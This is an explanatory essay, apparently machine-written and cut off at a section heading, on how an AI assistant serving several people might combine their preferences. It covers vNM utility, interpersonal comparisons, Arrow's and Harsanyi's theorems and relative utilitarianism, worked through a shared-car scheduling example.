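# How an AI serving many stakeholders should combine preferences that have no common scale

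## Why different people's preferences have no common unit

Preference aggregation means turning several people's preferences into one ranking or one choice. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. It took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem that still shapes much of the subject. Most classic cases concern elections and public policy, but the same problem now arises in software on a smaller scale. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* mentions an AI assistant that helps a family plan a vacation and has to combine what its members want.

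A *principal* is a person on whose behalf an AI acts, and a *multi-principal* AI has several principals at once. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) models this setting as a game in which one robot assists any number of people and must infer from their behaviour what each one values. With one person, the robot and the human share a goal, and the difficulty is communicating it. When there are several people, their goals differ, so the robot can't match all of them perfectly and has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The standard way of measuring preferences in economics measures each person separately, so the resulting numbers have no common unit for making that comparison.

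### Utility from lotteries

A ranking gives the order of someone's options but not the distances between them. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured the distances by asking about gambles, an idea Frank Ramsey had in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, the lottery's average payoff (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

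*Von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility* is a set of numbers, one for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Such numbers exist exactly when her preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and her comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). If she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is just as good to her as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses her preference between them (independence).

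People break the last condition fairly often. In an example from Maurice Allais, many people choose a sure $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No vNM utility fits both choices. vNM utilities therefore describe a somewhat idealized person, and the theory of aggregation mostly starts from that idealization.

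Even for the idealized person, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Amsterdam could get 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then get 4. If u is one valid set of numbers, then so is a·u + b for any b and any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both record the same temperatures. This does no harm within one person's life, but it becomes a problem when someone adds two people's numbers together.

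### The shared car

Suppose Ana and Ben share a car and an AI assistant that schedules it. Ana has an errand today and Ben has a medical appointment. The assistant can choose among four plans, and each user has told it their vNM utilities for the plans on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Plan | What happens | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the car stays parked (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| P | The car serves Ana's errand | 100 | 20 |
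| M | A compromise between the two trips | 62 | 57 |
| Q | The car serves Ben's appointment | 0 | 100 |

Ana's 62 for the compromise, M, means that she finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 62% chance of P and a 38% chance of D. Ben's 57 means that he finds M exactly as good as a lottery with a 57% chance of Q and a 43% chance of D. Ben gains a little from Ana's plan, but she gains nothing from his.

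Add up the columns and P wins with 120 points, one ahead of M at 119, with Q at 100. Now multiply Ben's numbers by ten, so that they read 0, 200, 570 and 1,000. No choice Ben could ever make is different. He preferred M for certain to a coin toss between Q and D when the comparison was 57 against 50, and he prefers it at 570 against 500. The sums, however, are now 300 for P, 632 for M and 1,000 for Q, and Ben gets the car. Multiply Ana's numbers by ten instead and she wins by a wide margin. Multiply both by ten and the ranking is what it was at the start, since only the ratio between the two units matters. (Adding a constant to one person's numbers has no effect either, because it raises all four totals equally.)

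Ben would not even be lying if he sent in the larger numbers. They represent his preferences as truthfully as the smaller ones do.

The *exchange rate* k is how much one point of Ben's utility counts relative to one point of Ana's, with both on the scales in the table. A plan's total is Ana's utility plus k times Ben's, which gives 100 + 20k for P, 62 + 57k for M and 100k for Q. P wins when k is below about 1.03 (38/37 exactly), the compromise M wins from there up to about 1.44 (62/43), and Q wins above that. D never wins at any positive k. The plain sum sets k to 1 and so picks P, but valuing Ben's points 3% more highly would make M the winner. Neither column gives a reason to choose one value of k over another.

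### Why the assistant cannot look up the exchange rate

The assistant has only each person's utility numbers, which don't show the *stakes*, meaning how much a decision really matters to that person. Ben's medical appointment may matter more than the errand, but it could be a routine check-up or one he has waited half a year for, and the errand could be picking up a parcel or collecting a frail parent. The same table fits all of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people can have identical preferences over every option and every lottery, even if the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

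An *interpersonal comparison* is a claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. According to *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971), vNM theory alone gives no way to discuss whether such comparisons are possible, because nothing in the theory depends on them. Arrow made the stronger claim that it makes no sense to add one individual's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's more practical explanation, from 1957, is that there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure to learn how their units are related.

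In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) work out what an external standard for comparing people's utilities would have to be. In their simplest case, each person's utility is the amount of some good they hold plus a term for everything else. One more unit of the good then adds exactly one point to anyone's utility, so the good can serve as a common unit. They generalize this to abstract "virtual commodities" and show that a planner who uses such a unit, and otherwise keeps to Arrow's conditions, must add up people's utilities.

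This helps less with the car than one might hope. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that equal scores mean equal well-being, and when several common units are available, their sums will generally rank the options differently. The cases they treat include three established proposals: John Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism (which rescales everyone's utility to the same range, then adds), and the Nash welfare function (which multiplies people's gains, equivalent to adding their logarithms). On their analysis, the three differ only in the common unit, and choosing among them requires economic or moral reasons from elsewhere.

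The assistant has no good way to avoid trading Ana off against Ben. Leaving the car parked is worse for both of them than the compromise, M. Tossing a coin between P and Q gives Ana 50 points on average and Ben 60. Compared with M, Ana loses 12 points and Ben gains 3, so the coin toss is also a trade. On a weighted sum, it beats M only when the exchange rate k exceeds 4, and at those rates giving Ben the car is better still. Neither parking the car nor tossing a coin is best at any positive exchange rate, while P, M and Q are each best over some range of rates. If the assistant picks one of those three plans, it is acting as if k lay in that plan's range, even if nobody had a rate in mind.

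Designers can easily miss this choice, because it may be hidden in a formula or a training procedure. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, define the assistant's task as maximizing a weighted sum of its users' utilities, within limits set by authority and privacy, with weights that come from outside. Doubling Ben's weight has the same effect as doubling his utilities, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody has fixed the scales. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, find a similar problem in how language models are trained. When the people who judge a model's answers disagree, fitting a single score to their judgments already aggregates their preferences and implicitly settles the trade-offs among their values. More information about the users would not remove the choice. *Who Chooses How Preferences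 Are Aggregated?* (2026) observes that in group recommendations, even when people express their preferences completely, it remains open how to combine them, and therefore who has the authority to decide that.

### Conditions on a rule

Since no fact about Ana and Ben determines k, social choice theorists usually write down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and then look for the rules that meet them.

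*Pareto* is the least controversial. If nobody prefers y to x and at least one person prefers x to y, the rule must rank x above y. P and M must therefore rank above D. So must Q, because Ben prefers it to D and Ana is indifferent between the two. Arrow used a weaker version that applies only when everybody strictly prefers x to y, so it doesn't determine how Q and D rank against each other.

*Anonymity* means that the result doesn't depend on who holds which preferences. If Ana and Ben swapped preferences, the ranking of the plans would stay the same. Some assistants should violate this condition. In one of Yang and colleagues' workplace tests, for example, a chief executive's instruction is supposed to override an engineer's. *Neutrality* means that the options' labels don't affect the result, so if two plans trade places in everyone's preferences, they trade places in the result. A rule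 that keeps the default unless a large majority wants something else is not neutral, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that such a bias can be justified, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

Two further conditions rely on the difference between the *menu*, the options available now, and the *setting*, all the options that could arise. If a taxi for Ben is possible on other days but not today, it is in the setting but not on the menu. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that the social ranking of the menu must not depend on preferences about options outside it, so Ben's opinion of taxis has no influence today. *Menu independence* requires that removing an option from the menu leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. If the clinic cancels and Q disappears, P and M must keep the same ranking relative to each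 other. Many authors instead state IIA for pairs, so that the social ranking of x against y may depend only on how people rank x against y. This version looks stronger, but it follows from the two conditions together.

Peitler and Schlag (2024) dispute both IIA and menu independence in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Against IIA, they cite an example from David Pearce in which four kindergarten children prefer x to y and a fifth prefers y to x. On that information x looks better, but x gives each of the four only 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. To see from the children's utilities how small the four gains are, one has to compare them with a worse outcome that is not on the menu, such as one of the four dying. Against menu independence, they borrow a case from Amartya Sen. A polite guest leaves the last apple in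 the bowl but takes one if there are two, so a second apple changes how the guest ranks taking the first against taking nothing. They argue that fairness between people may likewise depend on what else is possible.

The last condition is that the rule be *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can ever gain by reporting false preferences. Fickinger and colleagues point out that this matters for an assistant with several principals but not for an assistant with one. With several, the assistant pursues the combined good while each person pursues their own, so each has a reason to act as though they like or dislike something more than they do.

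### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only each person's ranking of the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), if there are at least two people and more than two options, no such rule can accept every possible combination of rankings, always return a proper social ranking (ties allowed, cycles not), respect unanimous strict preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair (the pairwise version of IIA), and also avoid a *dictator*, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. Majority voting, for instance, can fail to return a proper ranking. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

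Sen showed in 1970 that using utilities instead of rankings does not avoid this problem, even though utilities carry more information, as long as everyone's zero and unit remain arbitrary. In the car example, pairwise IIA requires comparing P and M alone. A permissible change of zero and unit can turn Ana's 100 and 62 into 100 and 0, or into 100 and 99, so the numbers show only that she prefers P. The strength of her preference appears only in comparison with a third plan, which pairwise IIA rules out. Peitler and Schlag state that, for people with vNM preferences, no rule can satisfy Pareto, anonymity, IIA and menu independence while yielding a social ranking that is itself of the vNM kind. In *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) found that, when both individuals and society have vNM utilities, Arrow's result carries over with an added continuity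 requirement but not without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that once gains and losses can be compared between people, some rules, such as adding up utilities, meet all of Arrow's conditions. Any rule that settles the dispute over the car therefore has to bring in a unit from outside or give up at least one of those conditions. Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from Pareto and the vNM conditions, but it doesn't determine the weights, which have to come from elsewhere.

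To judge each rule, then, we need to know which of the conditions it keeps and which it gives up to get an exchange rate. We also need to know what Ben can gain by misdescribing his preferences, and how much of that gain comes out of Ana's share. Finally, we need to know how the rule affects people whose stakes are very far apart, because the table would look the same if Ben's appointment mattered a hundred times more to him than the errand does to Ana.

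## Harsanyi's weighted sum and the weights it leaves open

The *planner* is whoever ranks the options on the group's behalf, whether an official, a software designer or the assistant itself. A planner could turn Ana's and Ben's numbers into one ranking by adding them, multiplying them, or looking only at whoever does worse. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a planner who is as consistent about lotteries as Ana and Ben are must add them.

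His theorem makes three assumptions. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM conditions. The planner's preferences satisfy them too. And the planner respects unanimous indifference (*Pareto indifference*), so if nobody minds which of two lotteries they get, the planner doesn't either. Now take any vNM utilities u₁, …, uₙ for the n people and any vNM utility v for the planner. There are then weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every option x,

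v(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

The same formula holds for lotteries, because everyone values a lottery at its average.

So far a weight could still be zero or negative. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a version that rules this out. Their planner satisfies the full Pareto condition, applied to lotteries, and the people satisfy Independent Prospects, which means that for each person there are two lotteries such that this person prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent. All the weights are then positive, and they are unique once the utility scales are chosen. Ana and Ben satisfy Independent Prospects. Only Ben cares whether the assistant picks Q or D. Only Ana cares whether it picks P or a lottery with a 20% chance of Q and an 80% chance of D, since both options are worth 20 to Ben.

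Independent Prospects means that nobody's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that would act on what humanity would want on reflection, and points out that almost all finite sets of utility functions are independent in roughly this way. That is true when there are plenty of options, but the condition requires more options than people. If an assistant has fifty users and four plans, the condition fails, and many different sets of weights give the same ranking.

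Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to accept the same probabilities. If Ana thinks the clinic will probably cancel and Ben doesn't, they judge the same plan by different odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a planner can respect unanimous preferences before the uncertainty resolves, or can respect them afterwards and apply a consistent decision rule to the results. These two approaches are compatible only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. When people disagree, the theorem no longer holds.

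### Why the planner has to add

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in various ways. Peitler and Schlag give a proof that needs only a *pay-off matrix*, with a row for each person and a column for each option. They add a row of ones to allow for the constant c. For the shared car the matrix looks like this:

| | D | P | M | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
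| Ana | 0 | 100 | 62 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 20 | 57 | 100 |

The planner's utilities form a fourth row, and we need to show that it is a weighted sum of the other three. If we leave out the compromise, M, for now, the three remaining columns are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of the rows matches any utilities the planner assigns to D, P and Q. For example, if the planner values Ana's plan and Ben's equally, with D at 0 and both P and Q at 100, a weight of 1 on Ben matches the planner's utility for Q, and a weight of 0.8 on Ana then matches it for P (0.8 × 100 + 20 = 100).

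Pareto indifference determines the planner's value for M. M's column equals 0.62 times P's plus 0.446 times Q's minus 0.066 times D's. Moving the negative term to the other side and dividing by 1.066 gives an equation between two lotteries. One gives M with a chance of about 94% and D otherwise, and the other gives P with a chance of about 58% and Q otherwise. Ana values both lotteries at about 58 and Ben values both at about 53, so each is indifferent between them, and the planner must be too. The second lottery is worth 100 to the planner, so M is worth 106.6, which matches the weighted sum (0.8 × 62 + 57).

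The same argument works with more people and more options. We drop dependent columns until the rest are independent, fit the weights to those, and use one pair of lotteries for each dropped column to show that the weights fit that column too.

In the car example, the theorem requires a planner who thinks P and Q are equally good to prefer the compromise, M, to both. Ranking M last would mean overriding a preference that Ana and Ben share in some choice. But the theorem takes the planner's comparison of P and Q as an input and doesn't determine what it should be.

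### Where k changes the winner

The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two weights. The exchange rate k is Ben's weight divided by Ana's. The planner who was torn between P and Q has a k of 1/0.8, or 1.25. M beats P when 62 + 57k is larger than 100 + 20k, which means that k is larger than 38/37. Every threshold is what Ana loses from a change of plan divided by what Ben gains from it.

| Change of plan | Ana loses | Ben gains | Worth making when k is above |
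|---|---|---|---|
| P to M | 38 | 37 | 38/37, about 1.03 |
| P to Q | 100 | 80 | 100/80, or 1.25 |
| M to Q | 62 | 43 | 62/43, about 1.44 |

As before, the winner changes only at 1.03 and 1.44. At the 1.25 threshold, P and Q tie on 125 points, but M wins with 133.25. That threshold would matter if M, the compromise, were unavailable.

A planner satisfies every assumption of the theorem whether k is 0.01 or 100. The theorem also applies to only one set of preferences at a time. If Ana's plans change tomorrow, the planner doesn't have to keep today's k, so an assistant could favour her on Monday and Ben on Tuesday and satisfy all the assumptions on both days. Requiring equal weights doesn't help either, because, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, one can always write the planner's ranking as an unweighted sum by choosing suitable utility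 scales. She accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism, although he believed he had shown more.

If someone supplies k from outside and keeps it fixed, the weighted sum satisfies both IIA and menu independence. Whether M beats P then depends only on k and on Ana's and Ben's points for those two plans.

### Where the weights might come from

A yardstick such as money is the most practical source. Suppose Ana would pay $40 to have the car for her errand, Ben would pay $50 to have it for his appointment, and each person's utility rises in proportion to money. One of Ana's points is then worth 40 cents and one of Ben's 50 cents, so k is 1.25 and the compromise wins. If the yardstick is time instead, Ana would give up two hours of her evening for the errand, and Ben, who works long shifts, would give up one hour for the appointment. Now k is 0.5 and Ana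 gets the car, though neither person's preferences have changed. Peitler and Schlag prove that rankings by total consumer surplus, the usual money measure of how well off buyers are, can depend on which of two goods serves as the unit.

Money's one real advantage is that people can transfer it. Moving from P to M costs Ana $15.20 and gains Ben $18.50. If Ben pays her $17, both are better off than under P, and nobody has to compare their welfare. Without the payment, choosing M because it has the higher dollar total simply favours Ben. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a seller charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law banned separate prices. The ban lowers the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so total consumer surplus is higher with the ban. The adults could afford to compensate the students,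 but typically they don't. Measuring welfare in money without transfers assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, which tends to favour people with more money.

The weights could also express the planner's own judgment. Karni and Weymark describe work by Ken Binmore, and by Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo, that treats the ratio of two weights as revealing how the planner converts one person's gains into another's. A designer who declares P and Q equally good thereby sets k to 1.25. It is therefore easy to get weights from a planner, and the disagreement is over what the planner is judging.

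Harsanyi's encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) treats a comparison of different people's utilities as an estimate of a fact. Someone with a spare concert ticket, for example, can be wrong about which friend would enjoy the concert most. Harsanyi supposes that psychological laws determine how much satisfaction a person with given characteristics gets from given circumstances. If we knew those laws, one utility function would cover everybody. Since we know little about them, we use rough personal estimates, and he expects significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds. He also concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure the admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art really get from it.

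John Broome holds instead that saying one person's benefit "counts for more" is already an ethical judgment. Nebel, who quotes this view, prefers to think that there is some independent way to make the comparison. If Harsanyi is right, learning that Ben has waited half a year for his appointment is evidence about k, and more such information would bring an assistant closer to the true value. If Broome is right, the information still matters, but somebody has to decide how much, and more data can't settle that. On either view, asking Ana and Ben how badly they need the car gives both a reason to exaggerate.

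Harsanyi's other argument uses an *impartial observer*, who ranks the plans without knowing which member of the group they will be, and has an equal chance of being each. To this observer, the shared car is a lottery between Ana's life and Ben's, and its value is the average of the two. Harsanyi thought this made equal weighting a matter of rationality. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, another online essay, quotes his claim that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates".

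But the observer must first put Ana's outcomes and Ben's on one scale. An observer who thinks that getting the car would improve Ben's day 1.3 times as much as Ana's will average their utilities with a k of 1.3 and choose M. An observer who puts the figure at 1.5 will choose Q. Equal chances usefully ensure that neither person counts for less because of who they are, but the comparison still depends on the observer's judgment. The attitude to risk is also disputable. John Rawls argued that people behind such a veil of ignorance would choose whatever is best for the worst-off person. Harsanyi points out that this requires comparing how well off people are, whereas a sum requires comparing only their gains and losses.

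Normalization, which the next section takes up, avoids all these sources by computing the weights from the preferences themselves.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

If k is settled, the planner maximizes a weighted sum of vNM utilities. Amartya Sen and John Weymark have objected that this need not be a sum of anything morally important. Ana's 62 for the compromise is based on which gambles she would accept, so it mixes how good M would be for her with how much she dislikes risk. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen accepted the mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem".

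A change of scale shows how much could depend on this. Suppose each person's welfare is really the square of their utility divided by 100. Ana and Ben still rank the plans as before, and scores of 0 and 100 don't change, but M drops to about 38 for Ana and 32 for Ben, and P drops to 4 for Ben. If k now multiplies Ben's welfare, the totals are 100 + 4k for P, 38 + 32k for M and 100k for Q. M no longer wins at any k. Even when P and Q tie, at a k of about 1.04, they have about 104 points each and M has only about 72. The compromise, M, looked good in the original table because Ana and Ben are cautious about gambles, and someone who cares about welfare as such might see no reason to reward that caution.

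But adding up welfare can lead a planner to choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose a lottery gives a 60% chance of P and a 40% chance of Q. Ana values it at 60 and Ben at 52, so both would rather have the compromise, M, for certain. A planner who averages total welfare with k = 1 gives the lottery 102 points and M 71, and so prefers the lottery. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees a conflict of this kind for any vNM planner whose ranking is not a weighted sum of vNM utilities.

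Harsanyi replied that if Sen agreed that the planner should maximize that sum, refusing to call it a sum of welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but with good reason. In her view, words such as "well-being" did not refer to a precise quantity before decision theory. People could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but how much better was partly undefined, and vNM utility is one acceptable way to define it. If so, the dispute is about what a word means. Ng (1999) goes further and argues that vNM utility is the welfare measure that utilitarians need. Karni and Weymark avoid the objection, which Weymark formalized, by making the openly moral assumption that differences in suitably scaled vNM utility are what should count. They describe their own arguments for this assumption as contentious.

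How serious the objection is for the car depends on the assistant's job. Ana and Ben want it to act on their behalf, which includes respecting their caution about gambles, so vNM utility seems the right quantity to add. An official who allocates medical care, however, is supposed to do people good, and might reasonably refuse to let a patient's willingness to take risks affect the allocation.

### The fair coin

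In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to requiring the planner's own preferences to satisfy the independence condition. Suppose two people have an equal claim to something indivisible, and the planner thinks it equally good for either of them to get it. The independence condition then implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to the first person outright. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) gives the example of a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. But most people would want a lottery. After a shipwreck in 1841, when a seaman named Holmes had helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat, an American judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

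The shared car raises the same difficulty if the compromise is unavailable. When k is 1.25, P, Q and a coin toss between them all score 125 points, so the weighted sum gives the assistant no reason to toss the coin rather than always give Ben the car.

Harsanyi denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer. Even if they did, he added, accidents of birth and personal history already distribute talents and misfortunes at random, and he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than that. Diamond's view also seems to lead to endless tossing, because once Ana has won, the planner faces the same choice between the same two people and has the same reason to toss again.

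Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that a planner should remember the first toss. Ana and Ben had equal claims before it, but they no longer do once Ana has won. The same reply applies to nature's lottery, and Epstein and Segal use the example against Harsanyi. If surgeons could swap organs without risk or cost, the state could respond to a person's kidney failure by doing nothing, or by picking a citizen at random and forcing an exchange. A utilitarian planner would be indifferent between these policies. Epstein and Segal's planner would do nothing, because chance has already determined who bears the loss.

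They also work out what a planner who values fair chances should maximize. They drop the independence condition for the planner (though not for the people) and put two others in its place. One is a weaker form of independence: if two lotteries are equally good, a mixture of one third and two thirds is as good as one of two thirds and one third. The other contradicts independence outright: if the planner finds two lotteries equally good but people disagree about which is better, an even toss beats both. The planner's formula must then be quadratic in people's expected utilities. One version for two people is A(a² + b²) + 2ab, where a and b are their expected utilities and A lies between 0 and 1. Giving one person a good worth 1 scores A. A fair toss gives each of them 0.5 and scores (A + 1)/2, which is always more. At A = 1 the formula ranks options just as the plain sum does. Reading this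 version as equal treatment takes more comparison between people than a weighted sum does, since their zero points must match as well as their units. (Nash bargaining can also rank a toss above both sure outcomes, and it conflicts with the vNM conditions for the same reason.)

Broome's reply keeps the weighted sum and describes the outcomes more fully. Losing the car after a fair toss is a different outcome from losing it because the assistant always sides with the other person. If Ana values losing fairly at 10 rather than 0, and Ben values it at 28 rather than 20, the toss scores 135 at a k of 1.25, against 125 for either plan without a toss, so the planner can choose it without breaking any condition. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can always do so without contradiction. Redescribing them is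 easier for an assistant than for an abstract planner, because the assistant can keep a record of past tosses and ask its users what a fair chance is worth to them. It has to ask because the utilities in the original table cover four plans for the car and leave out how the assistant chose among them.

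## Range normalization and relative utilitarianism

*Range normalization* gets an exchange rate from people's preferences alone, by treating the distance from a person's worst option to their best as equally large for everyone. It rescales each person's utility so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1:

normalized utility of x = (u(x) − u(worst)) ÷ (u(best) − u(worst)).

If Ben multiplies all his numbers by ten, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and his normalized utilities stay the same. Normalization removes the arbitrary zero and unit, and each number is now a probability in a lottery between the person's best option and their worst. Karni and Weymark interpret the difference between two options' numbers as how much chance of getting their favourite option a person would give up to have one rather than the other. Ana would give up 38 percentage points to have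 P rather than M, and Ben would give up 37 to have M rather than P.

In the shared-car example, each person's utilities already run from 0 for their worst plan to 100 for their best, so normalizing only divides them by 100, and k is 1. *Relative utilitarianism* adds up the normalized utilities and picks the plan with the highest sum. Here it picks the same plan as adding up the original points, where P beats M by 120 to 119, so Ana gets the car. If Ben had rated M at 59 instead of 57, M would have won.

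Relative egalitarianism keeps the rescaling but replaces the sum. Sprumont characterized this rule in 2013, and Marchant mentions it in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*. It ranks options by the lowest normalized utility anyone gets, using the next-lowest only to break ties. M wins under this rule because it gives both Ana and Ben at least 0.57, while P leaves Ben with 0.20 and Q leaves Ana with 0.

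### Deriving equal weights from axioms

Most theoretical work on relative utilitarianism aims to show that it is the only rule meeting certain reasonable conditions. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, open with Arrow's own remark that a rule which compares the strength of people's preferences must violate IIA. They accept this and weaken his conditions. They describe the main change as letting the social ranking respond to how intense people's preferences are. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

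Dhillon and Mertens keep IIA only for redundant options, which add nothing that a lottery over the other options couldn't already provide. Suppose the assistant could also send the car to fetch Ben's prescription from a pharmacy. Ana rates this trip at 0, the same as D and Q, and Ben rates it at 40. Both find it exactly as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of Q and a 60% chance of D, so the trip is redundant. Now suppose Ben rates the trip at 90 instead. The odds in the matching lottery change, but the combinations of expected utility that the assistant can give Ana and Ben stay the same. Dhillon and Mertens therefore require that such a change not affect how the planner trades one person off against another.

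Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation that shows what each axiom contributes. They imagine observing a planner's choices and inferring the exchange rate k between two people's utilities. For example, the planner who was indifferent between P and Q revealed a k of 1.25. When both utilities run from 0 to 1, Börgers and Choo call this rate the planner's *marginal rate of substitution*. A planner is relative utilitarian if this rate is always 1, whatever people prefer.

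The separability axiom requires the rate between any two users to depend only on those two users' preferences. A planner who protects minorities by giving extra weight to people with unusual tastes violates it. With three or more users, separability and Pareto together imply that each person's weight depends only on their own preferences. With only two users, the axiom rules nothing out, because there is no third person whose preferences could affect the rate.

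Börgers and Choo's invariance axiom covers only redundant options, like the pharmacy trip, but they apply it repeatedly. They change a person's utility for one option at a time, always keeping one other option at 1 and another at 0. To replace Ben's favourite, for instance, they raise the new favourite to 1, so that the two tie, and then lower the old one. Because Ben's weight doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences, they can assume at each step that everyone else is indifferent among the three options involved. That makes the changed option redundant, so Ben's weight stays the same. Such steps can turn any preferences he could have into any others, so the planner must give him the same weight whatever his preferences, even if they seem bad.

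At that point the users could still have different constants. Anonymity makes them equal.

One of the many scalings that Marchant mentions shows that anonymity would not be enough without invariance. It lets each person's utility run from 0 to the number of different levels at which they place the options. In the original table, Ana has three levels, because D and Q tie for her, and Ben has four, so k is 4/3 and the compromise wins. The rule is anonymous, because Ana and Ben would swap weights if they swapped preferences. But it violates invariance. If Ben's rating of the pharmacy trip moved from 40 to 57, the trip would tie with M, and he would lose a level and some of his influence.

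Marchant narrows this large family to relative utilitarianism with one more axiom. In a group of two, if each person's best option is the other's worst, the rule must choose both options or neither. If Ben had got nothing out of Ana's errand, P and Q would have to tie. This axiom comes close to assuming range normalization, and Marchant does not present his axioms as compelling.

Börgers and Choo's theorem has limits that matter for a small assistant. It requires at least three people, with no two exactly alike. Their construction also needs more than six times as many options as people, so three users would need at least 19 plans. They point out that possible income tax codes probably outnumber citizens, but Ana and Ben have only four plans for one car. They also don't offer a moral argument. Their axioms describe how a planner might behave, and Börgers and Choo leave open whether real planners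 behave that way.

Dhillon's earlier derivation, in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism* (1998), combined anonymity and a weak form of IIA with an "extended Pareto" axiom. Roughly, this axiom requires that merging Ana's and Ben's preferences first, then combining the result with a third user's, gives the same answer as combining all three at once. In *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, Börgers and Choo showed that one of the results she relied on is false as stated. Karni and Weymark call it an open question whether her axiomatization is correct. Dhillon and Mertens use a weak monotonicity condition instead of the extended Pareto axiom, and they require continuity.

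Karni and Weymark's own derivation does cover Ana and Ben, because it adds just one axiom to Harsanyi's theorem. Their impartiality axiom applies when two people disagree about a pair of lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. If the two opposed preferences are equally strong, the planner must be indifferent as well. They measure strength by the difference in normalized utility. Consider these two lotteries:

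| Lottery | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of P, 20% chance of D | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 96% chance of Q, 4% chance of D | 0 | 0.96 |

Ana prefers the lottery between P and D by 0.80, and Ben prefers the lottery between Q and D by the same amount. Impartiality therefore requires 0.80 + 0.16k to equal 0.96k, which holds only when k is 1. Under Harsanyi's conditions, a suitable pair of lotteries exists for any two people, so all the weights must be equal.

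This also stops the assistant from favouring Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, which Harsanyi's theorem allowed, because a planner who satisfies impartiality each day uses equal weights each day. Mongin and d'Aspremont wrote in 1998 that it appeared impossible to derive equal weights without an axiom linking the planner's treatment of different sets of preferences. Karni and Weymark's result shows that their claim was too strong.

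However, the axiom depends heavily on what "equally strong" means. If Karni and Weymark had measured each person's strength of preference in another unit, such as the number of levels, the same proof would have given equal weights in that unit. They openly chose the 0-to-1 scale on moral grounds. The scale treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who held in 1938 that such equality rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". If Ben's appointment matters far more to him than the errand does to Ana, a planner who follows Karni and Weymark deliberately disregards that difference.

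### Why the best and worst options?

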